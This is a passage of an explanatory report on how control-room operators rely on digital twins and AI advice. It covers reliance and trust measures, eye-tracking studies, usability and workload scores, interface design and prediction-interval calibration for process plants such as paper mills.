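Accuracy can also mislead. A second operator might switch to the twin's answer in all 24 cases where only the twin is right, but keep their own in just one of the 14 where only they are right. This operator also scores 81%, but has a relative self-reliance of 0.07 and would catch almost none of the twin's errors. Both operators score only one point higher than the twin would alone. That is just enough for the framework behind these scores to apply, because it defines appropriate reliance only where the person and the AI together achieve more than either would separately, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI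 Reliance* (2024).

Not all studies use these scores. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten compared participants' first and final decisions, as above. Another ten used the traditional view, which does not make that comparison. In the other two, even a helpful switch was labelled "beneficial over-reliance". Readers therefore need to check how each study defines over-reliance before comparing results. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so the scores have had little testing with people who know the job.

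### When trust and reliance disagree

The two kinds of measure can produce different results for the same people. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people check 20 verdicts, six of them wrong, by an AI that looks for cyberattacks on drones. People who read the AI's explanations on a dashboard reported almost the same trust as people who got them from a chat assistant (4.20 and 4.23), but relative self-reliance averaged 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the assistant. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference. However, each person's self-reliance score is based on at most six cases.

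In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern, a change in trust without a measurable change in behavior. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited drafts that a large language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Each researcher did one task with an ordinary interface, which linked the model's answers to passages in the papers, and another with PaperTrail. PaperTrail split each answer into separate claims, marked those that the papers did not support, and listed claims in the papers that the answer had left out.

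Trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how similar the edited text was to the draft, where 1 means the participant changed nothing. Similarity averaged 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who trusted the model more also edited less with the ordinary interface, but this link disappeared with PaperTrail.

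The participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system responded slowly. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". An operator in an alarm flood is under similar time pressure. An interface that makes operators more sceptical will not help much then unless it also makes checking faster.

Some participants may also have left passages alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of errors, and a sample of 26 could be too small to detect a modest change in editing. More importantly, similarity to the draft measures how much participants relied on it, but not whether that reliance was appropriate. A participant who checked every claim and found it correct would leave the text unchanged, and so would one who checked nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so their results cannot show whether participants'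 trust was better calibrated after it dropped.

### Eye movements

Questionnaires interrupt the work, and the two reliance scores require an extra decision each time. Some researchers therefore look for signs of trust they can record while people work. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect miscalibrated trust from where people look.

Wang and colleagues had participants watch aircraft and other targets move on a map. When an automated agent judged a target suspicious, an alert popped up and the participant accepted or rejected it. Each participant did 30 tasks at each of four levels of reliability, from 50 to 90%, and filled in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks. The researchers converted the trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and counted trust as calibrated if it was within 5% of the agent's actual reliability. If the agent was right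 80% of the time, for instance, a rating between 76 and 84 was calibrated, a lower one was under-trust and a higher one was over-trust.

Wang and colleagues then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognize these three states from eye movements. The most useful measures were how long the eyes rested on one point and how long they spent jumping between points. They interpret frequent jumps as checking, and therefore as a sign of under-trust.

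The program was right 80% of the time when it reported under-trust and 84% of the time when it reported over-trust. It detected 88% of under-trust cases but only 51% of over-trust cases, and classified nearly all the cases it missed as calibrated trust. An alarm built on this program would miss about half of over-trust cases, which are the ones most likely to let an error through.

Even these figures may be optimistic. They come from ten people aged 19 to 28, and Wang and colleagues report no test on people whose data was not used to train the program. The questionnaires covered only every sixth task, so a mathematical model estimated trust for the tasks in between, and the program was trained partly on those estimates. The experimenters also told participants before each session how reliable the agent would be, but no one can give an operator that information when a process has just gone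 wrong.

A more fundamental problem with the 5% rule is that it treats a trust rating of 80 as equivalent to 80% reliability, although nothing in the questionnaire connects the two numbers. Different wording could have changed the same people's classification from calibrated to over-trusting without changing their opinion of the agent.

Eye movements in a control room may also reflect something other than trust. Among the British railway signallers, close monitoring was not a sign of distrust. An operator's eyes may jump between displays because of an alarm, a shift handover or ordinary care.

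### Logging the use of advice in a power-grid control room

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) combined several measures in a setting much closer to a plant, a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Grid operators must make sure that the network would survive the sudden loss of any one line or transformer. A neural network called ACAT recommended changes, such as increasing the output of particular generators.

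The method collects four kinds of data. Software logs every change the participant makes to the simulated grid and when they make it. A chest strap records the variation between heartbeats as a sign of workload. After each trial, the participant rates their trust and workload, then answers interview questions. Wenskovitch and colleagues tried the method with one pilot participant, who worked through seven scenarios both with and without ACAT.

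In the trials without ACAT, the participant rated trust in the written operating procedures on the same questionnaire, so trust in ACAT can be compared with trust in what the operator would otherwise use. In five of the seven scenarios, trust in ACAT was lower on every part of the questionnaire, averaging between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures.

Wenskovitch and colleagues describe scenarios in which ACAT helped although the participant did not trust it. In one, the participant solved the problem with smaller changes to the grid when ACAT was available, but took 630 seconds with it and 417 without. The trial with ACAT came first, so practice cannot explain the smaller changes.

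However, the low trust may have been roughly right. In four of the seven scenarios, the participant made larger changes with ACAT than without it. ACAT often recommended cutting off some customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort, and the participant solved every scenario without doing so. ACAT was also an early prototype. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not score each recommendation as right or wrong, so the two reliance scores cannot be calculated to check whether the low trust was justified.

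In the interview, the participant gave a reason for the low use of ACAT that could not be seen in the logs. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know them by name, and the participant said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. An observer who saw only the logs might have attributed the low use to distrust.

Wenskovitch and colleagues scored the state of the grid by adding up how far each component was outside its operating limits. Scoring each recommendation would have been difficult, because an operator can often fix the same problem in several ways. A score of zero means that the participant's solution worked, whichever one it was. They also scored how much the participant had to change to reach the final state. A mill could similarly record how far the pulp ended up from its target and how much chemical the operator used.

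### Measuring calibration in a running plant

The most informative cases, in which the twin is wrong and the operator was right at first, are rare in a good system. Suppose the twin is right 95 times in 100, the operator's first answer is right 70 times in 100, and their errors are unrelated. Only three or four decisions in every hundred will then show whether the operator keeps a correct answer despite bad advice. Collecting 14 such cases, as in the example above, would take about 400 decisions, or 100 shifts at four decisions a shift. Even then, an operator who kept the correct answer in seven of the 14 might have a true rate anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. During those months the operator would also learn, and engineers might update the twin.

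A full-scope simulator, a replica control room that runs on a model of the whole plant, can produce as many faults as the experimenter wants. But operators who see the twin fail six times in 20 will probably become warier than they would be at work, where it fails once a week. Walker and colleagues add that trust can be well calibrated in familiar situations but badly in new ones. They suggest measuring a driver's experience by the range of situations encountered rather than the distance driven. For a mill, this would mean separate scores for steady running, grade changes and upsets, which would leave even fewer cases for each.

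Doses are also hard to score because the result arrives late, and only for the dose that was used. If the operator switches from their own dose to the twin's and the pulp reaches its target, nobody knows whether the operator's dose would have worked too, and the reliance scores require the outcome of both. A simulator can run both doses from the same starting point, but its results are accurate only if it models the tower accurately.

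Forecasts are easier to score than doses. Before seeing the twin's forecast, the operator could write down an estimate of the pulp's brightness in two hours, then see the forecast and revise the estimate. If nobody changes the dose in the meantime, the mill can check all three numbers against the laboratory result. The mill would still have to decide how large an error counts as wrong. The operator would also need a spare minute each time, so this method couldn't be used during most upsets.

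## How are control-room screens designed and tested for usability?

Operators can catch a digital twin's errors only if they can find the measurements that contradict it, so screen layout is important. In the power-grid pilot, for example, a more accurate model would not have solved the problem of unfamiliar equipment numbers. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can do particular tasks with an interface, so a screen that suits the engineer who tunes the twin may not suit an operator on the night shift.

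### Rules for laying out a screen

Control-room displays should give an overview before any detail. Operators who see one pump at a time may miss trouble elsewhere in the plant, a problem called the keyhole effect. ISA-101, a standard for process-industry interfaces that the International Society of Automation first published in 2015, therefore arranges displays in four levels. Öberg (2026) summarises the levels in *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis from the University of Gothenburg. The examples in the table are invented.

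| Level | What it shows | Example from a bleaching plant |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Overview** | The state of the whole system | Brightness after each stage, chemical use, active alarms |
| **2. Unit** | One area of the process | The bleaching tower, with its temperature, dose and forecast brightness |
| **3. Detail** | What the operator needs for one task | The chlorine dioxide pump and its valve |
| **4. Diagnostics** | In-depth information for troubleshooting | The error log of the brightness sensor |

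The standard also covers the whole life of an interface. A company should write down its design principles and a style guide before anyone draws a screen, and review later changes before making them. The standard leaves exact colours and layouts to that style guide.

A digital twin's advice and the evidence against it can easily end up on different display levels. If the recommended dose appears on the unit display but the only sign of a dirty sensor is in the diagnostics, an operator has to suspect the sensor before seeing any evidence that it is dirty. A short warning beside the dose would solve this.

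Trends matter because a single number does not show where the process is heading. A brightness of 86% is reassuring if it was 84% an hour ago but worrying if it was 88%. One of Öberg's interviewees, a performance manager in oil and gas, said that the effect of a new set point may take hours or even several shifts to appear. Two others wanted trend displays to go back weeks instead of days, to see what had led up to earlier shutdowns.

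Values that operators compare should be close together, because people forget numbers while they move between screens. Designers draw the normal plant in shades of grey and keep bright colours for abnormal conditions, because a red alarm is harder to notice if running pumps are already green and hot pipes are already red. They also mark abnormal conditions with a shape or a label, since some operators are colour-blind. A twin's recommendation should not use an alarm colour, or operators may mistake it for a warning from the control system.

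Finally, a control should look and behave the same on every screen, and stay in the same place, so that operators can use it without thinking about it. These rules are easier to follow in a new control room than in an old one. Öberg's interviewees described screens that had become crowded because companies keep adding displays and rarely remove any. Sometimes nobody noticed a deviation until the next shift arrived. A panel for a digital twin adds to the crowding unless the company removes something else.

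### Where operators look

Eye tracking can show whether a layout groups the right values together. Most trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film the reflection to work out where the person is looking (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023, *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*). The eye takes in information during fixations, when it stays still, and moves between them in quick jumps called saccades.

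Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2022), in *Operator's Eye Gaze Analytics for Evaluating Usability of Human Machine Interfaces*, tracked the gaze of eight graduate students as they dealt with six disturbances in a simulated ethanol plant with three screens. The researchers looked for frequent, long jumps in gaze. Such jumps suggest that people use two values together but the designer has placed them far apart, which slows the response.

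Wang and colleagues took frequent gaze jumps as a sign of under-trust, but a bad layout can cause them too. To measure trust in a twin from gaze, researchers would first have to make sure that the screen shows the advice next to the evidence for it.

Shahab (2023), in *Enhancing Human Machine Interface design using cognitive metrics of process operators*, used gaze data to redesign a control-room screen so that its layout would depend less on designers' subjective judgement. Shahab calculated which values people often used together (the association metric) and which they used most (the salience metric), and based the new layout on the results. In tests, operators worked more efficiently with the new screen.

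This method is limited because it relies on what people looked at on the old screen. Values that matter only in a rare fault, or that the old layout made hard to find, will score low on both metrics. At Texas City, few operators would have routinely compared the tower's inflow with its outflow, since the two were on different screens. A layout based on their habits could have kept those readings apart.

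Balaji and colleagues built a simulated operator that could one day make such tests cheaper. Their "human digital twin" models a person rather than a plant. It follows 48 if-then rules to notice an alarm, find the variable, open its trend and move a valve. In 426 trials, its gaze patterns resembled those of ten people who completed 110 similar tasks. Designers might use it to discard poor layouts early, but they would still need to test real operators to find out whether people notice bad advice.

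### Displaying the physics of the process

Ecological interface design bases screens on the physical constraints of a process rather than on operators' habits. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed it in 1992 to help people deal with problems that designers had not foreseen. Designers first work out what the plant is for and which physical laws govern it, such as the conservation of mass and energy. They then display these relationships on screen so that operators can see when one no longer holds.

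For a tank, the relationship is simple:

change in stored liquid = inflow − outflow

If 500 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank and 450 flow out, the stored volume must grow by 50 cubic metres an hour. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars joined by a line whose slope shows how fast the level should rise. If the level gauge shows a fall instead, at least one of the three instruments is wrong or liquid is escaping. The operator can notice the problem without having seen it before and without an alarm for it.

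*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes the most relevant test, which used a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

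The experiment used three kinds of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and pumps. The advanced one added small trend curves and some graphics to those diagrams. The ecological one showed, among other things, balances of mass and energy. All three had the same alarm displays. After six hours of training and a one-hour refresher, each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the scenarios but not in the other three.

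Lau and colleagues scored operators' performance before the first alarm separately from their performance in the 30 to 40 minutes after it. Experts had listed the ideal actions for each scenario in advance, and an observer gave the operator up to three points for each action. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

Overall, the three displays did not differ reliably (p = 0.41). But the ecological display had a clear advantage in one situation, when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm and procedures did not cover the fault. This pattern (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. The advantage disappeared once the alarms started.

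Theory had predicted that it would last. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then operators were mostly carrying out actions they had already chosen, using controls that worked the same way in all three displays.

The main finding is based on very little data. Each operator completed six scenarios, one for each combination of display and fault type, so each met an unforeseen fault with the ecological display only once. The monitoring period lasted five to ten minutes. But the ecological display's advantage is more impressive because the operators knew the traditional layout from their own plant and had only seven hours' training for the experiment.

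This experiment did not involve AI. Still, a twin's forecast would be most useful in the minutes before the first alarm, and the operator could check it against a display of mass and energy balances. The check is weaker if the twin and the display depend on the same faulty sensor.

### A usability test, step by step

*Beyond the Lab (2023)* examines using machine learning to predict lead times (how long jobs take from start to finish) for manual tasks in biopharmaceutical manufacturing. The invented test below shows how developers could check whether planners can use a tool that makes such predictions.

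The developers would start by choosing test users who resemble the people who will do the work, such as production planners and shift supervisors, both new and experienced. The data scientists who built the model know too much about it to be good test users. Each task should describe a goal without naming any button, for example, "This batch has to be ready by noon on Thursday. When is the latest you can start?" The developers would also decide in advance what counts as a correct answer.

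In a think-aloud session, each participant works alone and says what they are looking for, what they expect to happen and what surprises them. The observer does not help. Suppose a planner says, "It says 14, but I don't know if that's hours or working hours", and then guesses wrong. The developers learn why the planner made the error, which they could not have learned from a log of clicks.

Evaluators also count errors, requests for help and unfinished tasks, and measure how long each task takes. Thinking aloud slows people down, so the times should come from separate, silent runs. An operator who must answer the radio cannot comment on everything, so the observer can record the session and ask the operator to explain it afterwards, though people may then make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

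A few participants are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that it shows up at least once among n participants is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five participants, a problem that affects 30% of users has an 83% chance of appearing, but one that affects 10% has only a 41% chance. Several small tests are therefore better than one large one. The developers fix the worst problems, for example by writing "14 working hours, ready Wednesday at 3 p.m." They then repeat the test with new participants, because the first group has already learned the tool. The revision has worked if the new participants can complete the tasks without help.

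A usability test of control-room screens should run on a simulator and include steady running, a grade change, a start-up and an upset. It should also cover controls that people rarely use. An emergency button, for instance, confused participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant.

### Scores for usability and workload

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986, turns users' opinions into a score from 0 to 100. After using a system, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. Each favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each unfavourable one contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives the score:

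SUS = 2.5 × [(sum of odd ratings − 5) + (25 − sum of even ratings)]

Suppose an operator rates the odd-numbered statements 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, for a total of 20, and the even-numbered ones 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. The score is 2.5 × [(20 − 5) + (25 − 10)] = 75, which is not a percentage. Scores for many kinds of products average about 68, so 75 is fairly good.

The scale is quick to use and makes it easy to compare two versions of a screen, but it does not show what is wrong with either. Averages from small groups are also imprecise. If the scores of eight operators have a standard deviation of 15, the average is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

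NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA, measures workload. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. Higher ratings mean more workload, and on the performance scale a higher rating means a worse result. The original method weights the six ratings by how much each mattered in the task, but many researchers average them without weights.

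*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* shows why the separate ratings are worth reporting. Students followed an emergency procedure with software that either waited for their consent or mostly ran by itself while they supervised. Workload averaged 22.2 with consent and 25.4 with supervision, but the difference could be due to chance. Time pressure was clearly higher with supervision, at 28.1 compared with 19.1, perhaps because the software set the pace.

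The students also did a second task at the same time, and responded to it faster when the software mostly ran by itself. Faster responses normally indicate spare capacity, so this result conflicts with the ratings of time pressure. Low reported workload can also be a bad sign, because operators who have stopped checking a twin's advice would report less effort than those who check it every time.

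### Scores for situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what the process is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on people's own judgement. After a task, they rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood what was happening. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

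An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. The weakness of self-rating is that people who have misunderstood the situation usually do not know it. The board operator at Texas City believed the level in the tower was falling, and might well have rated understanding highly.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests what operators know while they work. The experimenter signals that a question is ready, and the operator accepts it when they have time. The question might be "Will the pulp leaving the tower in an hour be above or below target?" The screens stay on, so the operator can look up the answer. A long delay before accepting suggests high workload, and a quick correct answer suggests the operator knew the answer or knew where to find it.

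Asking operators questions while their screens stay visible suits control rooms, where operators don't have to memorise a thousand values. But the questions interrupt the work and can draw attention to a problem the operator had missed. The experimenter also has to know the right answer, which is easy on a simulator but much harder in a running plant.

### When a usable screen gives wrong advice

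None of these scores measures whether the advice on the screen is right. Suppose a designer puts the bleaching twin's recommended dose in large type above a single "Accept" button. Operators finish faster, make fewer slips and report less effort. They also give the screen a higher usability score, partly because one of the questionnaire's ten statements is "I felt very confident using the system". But if a dirty sensor makes the twin recommend too much chemical, the screen also helps operators enter the wrong dose faster.

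Even SPAM can miss an operator's failure to realise that a forecast is wrong, because the operator may still correctly report the forecast on the screen. To detect the failure, the experimenter must compare the operator's answer with the true state of the simulated tower.

A usability test for a decision-support system should include tasks in which the advice is wrong, and measure how often operators notice. It should also include enough good advice that participants do not learn to reject everything. A designer can then compare two screens on relative self-reliance as well as on speed and satisfaction. If operators miss more errors with the faster screen, the time it saves may not be worth it.

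### Interfaces that adapt

An adaptive interface changes what it displays to suit the situation or the user. During an alarm, for example, it could enlarge the relevant trend and hide the rest. Öberg describes several degrees of user control over such changes. The system may offer alternatives, propose one change for approval, or make the change itself, leaving the user able only to end it.

Hiding information could reduce the time operators spend searching, but it conflicts with the rule that items should stay in the same place. Operators could also miss the measurement that would have exposed a wrong diagnosis.

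Öberg interviewed eight people about adaptive interfaces that use generative AI. Only one was working as an operator and another was an operator leader, both in pulp and paper, although the thesis's abstract calls the interviewees operators and focuses on oil and gas. The three from oil and gas were a process control designer, a project leader and a performance manager, and the other three worked on interface design or AI.

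The operator and the operator leader both disliked the idea of a screen that rearranges itself. The operator had learned where everything was and expected changes to slow down finding faults. The operator leader compared such changes to somebody moving the folders on a computer desktop. But both wanted help solving problems. The operator liked the idea of an alarm screen in a fixed place that would suggest actions and show what had worked the last time the same alarm occurred.

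The leader was open to forecasts, but the operator saw no need for software to predict trends that operators can predict themselves. The operator was more interested in simulating the effect of a change before making it, which a digital twin could do. This operator already worked with an AI monitoring system that was mostly reliable but could freeze when values moved far from normal, so someone had to intervene manually.

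The AI specialist warned that an adaptive screen gives operators one more thing to track, which is most dangerous when they have little time to react. Öberg therefore recommends keeping adaptation within fixed areas of the screen, reducing it when time is short or the system is uncertain, and always letting operators override it. The system should also explain why it has highlighted or hidden something.

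These recommendations are plausible, but no operator has tested them in use. Öberg illustrated them with static pictures, and six interface designers tried three of the six principles in a one-hour online workshop, with ten minutes for sketching. ABB, which sells control systems, supported the thesis. One picture shows water and sediment rising in an oil separator, with a line for the AI's forecast if the operator takes the recommended action. To judge that recommendation, an operator would also need to see what is likely to happen without the action, and how far either forecast could be wrong.

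## How can a digital twin show when its predictions are unreliable?

A digital twin can show a range around each forecast instead of a single number, along with a record of how often the measured value fell inside earlier ranges. It can also warn the operator when the process enters conditions that are new to the model. All of this depends on regular checks against accurate measurements. Engineers have good methods for calculating such ranges, but researchers have rarely tested whether seeing them helps control-room operators make better decisions.

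### Why a twin's accuracy changes

A digital twin's predictions gradually become less accurate when the plant no longer matches the data its model learned from. Engineers call this model drift. For example, a dirty brightness sensor can make the bleaching twin start its forecasts from a false value. A worn pump may deliver less chemical than its setting implies, or the mill may buy a different wood whose pulp needs a larger dose to reach the same brightness.

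Accuracy can also drop suddenly when the process runs outside the range of the training data. How far it drops depends partly on the kind of model. In the antibody example from Shahab and colleagues, all the training runs produced less than 580 milligrams of antibody per litre and all the test runs produced more. The error grew by 5–10% for the hybrid model and 50–80% for the data-driven ones. The data-driven models used partial least squares, which extends straight-line trends beyond the data whether or not the cells follow them. The hybrid model also had to obey mass balances, which hold at any yield. These percentages are increases in error, so a hybrid model that was already inaccurate would remain so.

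A single forecast can be much worse than a model's average error suggests. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu et al., 2025) describes a test rig at Texas A&M University that imitates a small nuclear reactor with electric heaters and three loops of circulating fluid. Its digital twin combines a physics model with a neural network. In one case, the twin had to predict what would happen if demand for electricity rose from zero to 1,889 watts. It predicted an output of 1,096 watts, which was 42% too low. Its other predictions were better, with heating power 6.6% too high and temperatures off by about 3 degrees on average.

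Lim and colleagues think the network had not captured the complicated relationship between heating and electrical power, especially near the limits of the operating range. The forecast also extended much further ahead than those in their main accuracy test, in which the network predicted power ten seconds ahead with an average error of 260 watts. The twin simulated nearly six minutes in this forecast, and the error was 793 watts.

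A simple heat balance could have exposed the mistake. The rig generates no electricity, so the researchers calculate electrical output as 45% of the heat that reaches the last loop. The twin predicted that the heaters would supply 5,332 watts, but its forecast of electrical output implied that only about 2,400 watts would reach that loop. The true figures were 5,000 watts supplied and about 4,200 reaching the loop. An operator who knew roughly how much heat the rig loses could have seen that the twin's two predictions were inconsistent.

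Lim and colleagues suggest that operators could learn to compensate for such errors. This would work if the output were always about 42% too low, but one case is not enough to establish that.

### Prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the measured value with a stated probability. The bleaching twin could forecast brightness as a 90% interval of 85 to 87% instead of a single value of 86%. *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026) cites research on a public transport app in which people often took single-number forecasts to be more accurate than they were. An interval makes that mistake less likely if its stated probability is right.

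Coverage is the share of measured values that actually fall inside their intervals:

coverage = measured values inside their intervals ÷ number of forecasts

Suppose the twin makes 200 forecasts with a stated 90% interval, and 150 of the intervals contain the laboratory result. Coverage is then 75%. If the intervals were accurate, about 180 would contain the result, give or take roughly eight, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. An operator who believes the display expects one miss in ten forecasts but gets one in four, so the display encourages over-reliance. Intervals that are too wide encourage under-reliance, because they make good forecasts look doubtful.

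The overall figure can hide much worse coverage in the conditions that matter most. The same 200 forecasts might break down like this:

| Operation | Forecasts | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 160 | 138 | 86% |
| Grade changes | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| **Total** | **200** | **150** | **75%** |

This twin's prediction intervals are slightly too narrow during steady running and nearly useless during grade changes, when the operator has the most reason to consult them.

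Even with good coverage, an interval can be too wide to be useful. An interval from 0 to 100% brightness would always contain the result but would not help the operator. If the mill accepts pulp between 87 and 89%, an interval of 85 to 91% is too wide to show whether the dose needs to change.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) gives mills a reason to fix a faulty interval rather than leave it in place and warn operators about it. Participants received help in noticing that an AI's stated confidence was too high or too low. Most noticed, but they still struggled to adjust. They trusted the confidence scores less, and people who distrusted the scores tended to distrust the predictions too. They also rejected more of the AI's help than they should have.

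### Correcting the intervals

The simplest way to recalibrate an interval is to base its width on the twin's recent errors. Suppose the interval has been the brightness forecast plus or minus 1 point. Engineers rank the last 200 errors by size, smallest first, and find the one that about 90% of them do not exceed. The usual rule picks the 181st (201 × 0.9, rounded up). If that error is 1.6 points, the new interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.6 points.

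Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can inspect, but it guarantees 90% coverage only on average, and only if future errors resemble past ones. To get good coverage during grade changes, engineers would need a separate list of errors from those periods, and it may take months to collect enough.

When conditions keep changing, the software can adjust the interval after every result:

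new half-width = old half-width + s × (miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and s sets how quickly the interval changes. With s at 0.2 points, each miss widens the interval by 0.18 points on each side and each hit narrows it by 0.02. The changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses, which is the target. In a mill, though, each result arrives hours after its forecast, so several forecasts may miss before the interval widens.

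Widening the interval shows the forecast's uncertainty more accurately but does not improve the forecast. If the half-width grows from 1 point to 4, the model needs repair.

### Detecting drift

Engineers can detect drift by looking for a pattern in the twin's errors. If the twin is working properly, its forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of 25 unrelated errors should stay within about 0.24 points of zero. If the pulp has averaged half a point darker than forecast over the last 25 results, something has probably changed.

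Software can also check the inputs, which gives an earlier warning because it doesn't require waiting for the pulp to leave the tower. If the training data covers temperatures from 60 to 75 degrees and the tower is now at 80, the twin can mark its forecast as an extrapolation. The software also has to check combinations of measurements, because a high temperature and a low flow may each appear in the training data but never together.

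PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, describes software that gives each digital twin in a refinery a "health index". The index combines the gap between the twin's predictions and plant data, the quality of that data, and the twin's calibration history. When the index crosses a threshold, the software recalibrates the model and notifies the engineers. A large refinery and petrochemical complex began a pilot in early 2024. The article promotes a supplier's product, and the benefits it lists, such as 4,000 engineering hours saved per year, are projections.

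Automatic recalibration is risky because a dirty sensor and a worn pump can both make predictions disagree with measurements, but only the worn pump justifies changing the model. If the software adjusts the twin to match a dirty sensor, the disagreement disappears and the forecasts become wrong. This is presumably one reason to include data quality in the index. The warning should also reach the control room, since the night-shift operator will use the forecasts before an engineer has looked at them.

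### What operators at a paper mill wanted to see

Ljungberg and Kjellberg designed an uncertainty display with operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill in Sweden, for a master's thesis at ABB. The mill grinds wood chips into pulp and brightens it with dithionite. Bleached pulp takes 3 to 14 hours to replace the unbleached pulp in the storage towers. Operators use a fixed recipe to decide when to start bleaching. They start early because if they start too late, the pulp may be too dark to sell. Starting too early wastes chemicals, but they can correct pulp that is too bright with cheap dye.

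A forecast could help operators wait longer, but only if it showed how late the bright pulp might plausibly arrive. If it showed only that the pulp should arrive in four hours, operators would still have to guess at a safety margin.

The researchers interviewed six operators, all men, for 20 to 30 minutes each. Their experience ranged from less than three years to more than 20. None of them used a predictive system. The researchers also spent half a day at a Södra Cell pulp mill, mainly with one operator who had two years' experience. The mill already used AI in bleaching, and the operator said the mill had removed an earlier predictive system because its predictions were inaccurate.

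Experienced operators at Holmen departed from the recipe when they thought it was wrong. Newer ones followed it, or asked a colleague or the shift leader. Several operators wanted to know how certain a prediction was and whether the system considered the same factors they did. They disagreed about whether the system should show how accurate its past predictions had been. One said that without this information, "I would take the predictions with a pinch of salt." Another objected that it would give "a false sense of security" because conditions always change.

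From the interviews, the observation and earlier research, Ljungberg and Kjellberg drew up six guidelines and tried four of them in workshops with ten designers, researchers and students. They dropped a guideline about showing both positive and negative outcomes, because participants could not work out how to apply it and no operator had asked for it. They later added one about what-if analysis. The final six say that a display should:

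- suit the users' context, experience, needs and tasks
- avoid clutter and unnecessary mental effort
- show how certain each prediction is
- explain the prediction clearly
- show how the system has performed in the past
- let users change the inputs and see what happens to the forecast.

These are sensible but broad. They do not say how wide an interval should be, for instance, or how to check it.

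### The prototype and its four testers

The researchers then built an interactive prototype with invented data. Its main screen showed predicted brightness as a line inside a blue band, which was blurred to show uncertainty. A gauge and a percentage showed the system's confidence, and cards listed the factors behind the prediction. Operators could point at an icon to learn why the prediction was uncertain, or change inputs such as the volume of pulp in a what-if panel. A second screen compared past predictions with actual results.

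Ljungberg and Kjellberg's choice of a blurred band is debatable, because they cite a study of epidemic forecasts in which people did better with small circular symbols than with blur. They chose blur because that study also found some support for it and because they found it more intuitive.

Four operators from another shift at Holmen, three of them with at least 20 years' experience, tried the prototype. The researchers asked them to think aloud, which most found difficult, then interviewed them and gave them the Van der Laan acceptance scale. This questionnaire scores usefulness and satisfaction from −2 to +2. The researchers added three questions about whether the display was clear, easy to understand and reliable.

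| Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Satisfaction | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Clarity and reliability | 0.67 | 1.09 |

All three averages are positive, but one of the four operators gave consistently negative ratings. With so few participants, the average usefulness score among all operators could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to the top of the scale. The scores are therefore not enough to show that operators would accept the display.

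A test with four people can still reveal problems. One operator did not understand the colours around the forecast line, and if a quarter of all operators had the same difficulty, a test with four would have a 68% chance of finding it. Another operator said the confidence figure meant little without context. The prototype showed 42%, which most participants took to be the chance that the prediction would match the outcome. Ljungberg and Kjellberg count this as a correct reading, but brightness varies continuously, so a forecast almost never matches exactly. The figure is therefore ambiguous unless the display shows how close a forecast must be to count as a match. After the test, the researchers added the target brightness to the display and explained the confidence figure more fully.

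One operator said he would find it hard to trust a system that used the mill's sensor readings, because the mill rarely calibrated its sensors. This problem is more serious, and no display can solve it. If the twin learned from a sensor that reads one point too high and the mill checked its forecasts against the same sensor, the intervals could have perfect coverage while every forecast was a point too high. To find the error, the mill would have to check the forecasts against laboratory samples.

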